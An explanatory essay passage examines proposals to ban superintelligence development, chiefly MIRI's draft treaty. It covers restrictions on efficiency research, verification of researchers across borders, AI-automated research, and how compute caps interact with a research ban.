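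Scher and colleagues also concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but argue that it is necessary. They think most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so governments could begin with limits on funding and publication. Biologists voluntarily gave up some dangerous genetic experiments after a conference at Asilomar in 1975, and a centre founded in 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues answer the objection that tracking researchers could help authoritarian governments by arguing that superintelligence might otherwise leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This comparison will persuade readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, but those who doubt that it is coming will see little benefit to justify the surveillance.

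Some critics reject the aim altogether. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* attacks a 2025 petition for a ban as a "shortsighted manifesto" and calls for faster development with strong governance. It warns that a ban would hand the advantage to adversaries. That warning also applies to MIRI's draft treaty, which is much more detailed than the petition. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as some precedent for monitoring and enforcement. Those treaties are mixed evidence, since North Korea left the nuclear one and built weapons. MIRI's draft provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, military action against anyone building superintelligence.

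Even supporters of a ban have trouble saying exactly what it should cover. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that benign AI work is hard to distinguish from dangerous work. One person working on the treaty wrote in an online discussion that the team did not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII.

The ban is difficult to apply to safety research because some of that research also saves compute. MAGIC's smaller, easier-to-understand networks would be both safer and more efficient. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training on human ratings can save a great deal of compute, but it is also a standard way to make models refuse harmful requests. Environmental research conflicts with the ban more directly. Halving the operations in a training run saves electricity, but a large enough saving would bring the research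 under Article VIII. The draft restricts more efficient chips partly because they use less power, which would make a data centre easier to conceal.

Under the proposal, researchers could ask the technical body whether their project was allowed, and the body could revise the categories as the field changed. Some ambiguous work could continue under supervision as controlled research. Scher and colleagues expect little harm outside AI but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within it. A university group that has to wait for a ruling might well choose another subject, so the ban could also discourage research that it doesn't prohibit.

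### Verification across borders and research by AI systems

Research leaves fewer physical traces than a data centre. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials could interview each other's researchers, with the home government present if it wanted. They could also track where people with relevant experience work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could receive asylum.

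Scher and colleagues think limiting research is feasible because few people advance the most capable models. They counted 2,708 contributors listed by OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot for one model each, then raised the estimate to about 5,000 to allow for other companies. The most important contributors probably number in the hundreds. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

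The smaller figures fit large training projects better than efficiency research. Building a leading model takes a big team, but seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's earlier dataset came from universities. According to the draft, work on alternative kinds of AI might also need only a few people and ordinary computers. Monitoring 5,000 company employees could therefore miss some of the research of greatest concern.

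Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments may not open classified programmes to inspectors. Even a country with no secret programme would have to convince its rivals that it had none. But he argues that a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers in secret while there are so few of them. He also points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. However, those inspectors could count missiles, and ideas can't be counted in a comparable way.

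AI systems that do research would also weaken the regime, because interviews and employment records are of little use if a program makes the discoveries. Running a model takes few chips, so governments would have to monitor the use of existing models, even on small clusters, as well as the training of new ones. Barnett and the other drafters therefore want development to stop before developers train a model that can automate AI research.

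This reply depends on when the treaty begins. Scher and colleagues judged that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up superintelligence development by much. OpenAI has since moved much more of its research compute to AI systems, though it remains uncertain whether they can replace researchers. A treaty that began now would probably need more control over inference than the 2025 draft provides.

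Automation is also an argument against a long halt, because AI systems might help solve the safety problems that the halt is meant to provide time to solve. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve those problems quickly, and that stronger ones would be dangerous to build before anyone has solved them.

### What a research ban does to efficiency research

The three approaches affect the main kinds of research as follows.

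| Kind of research | Fixed cap | Cap that falls as methods improve | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger general-purpose models | Stops at the cap | Stops at a shrinking cap | Stops at 10²⁴ FLOP |
| More efficient training | Free, and often more attractive than before | Free, but public gains lower the cap | Restricted |
| More efficient AI chips | Free | Free | Restricted |
| Specialised applications | Free below the cap | Free below the cap | Encouraged, with possible exemptions |

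The draft agreement restricts research as well as compute, to prevent improvements to general models that would still be possible under a fixed compute cap alone. It would probably push researchers towards applications, safety evaluations and the study of existing models, which are the main kinds of AI work it allows.

The cap and the ban also work against each other. Where a cap makes each operation more valuable, it raises the reward for using the methods the ban forbids. The list of approved techniques reduces this reward for developers who obey the rules, but not for countries outside the treaty. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains depended on scale. If so, the conflict would be milder, because a cap would make many new methods less useful. It would also make a research ban less necessary, as Forethought argues.

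Much of the efficiency work that DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories have published makes finished models cheaper to run. The draft is unclear about whether it would restrict this work. Article VIII mentions only training methods, chips and threats to verification, but the commentary also counts better inference algorithms as algorithmic progress, and the version on the book's website restricts efficiency in deployment and use. If the work is allowed, researchers could go on making existing models cheaper for the public, and many efficiency specialists would probably turn to that. They would have to leave general-purpose AI or work under supervision if it is restricted.
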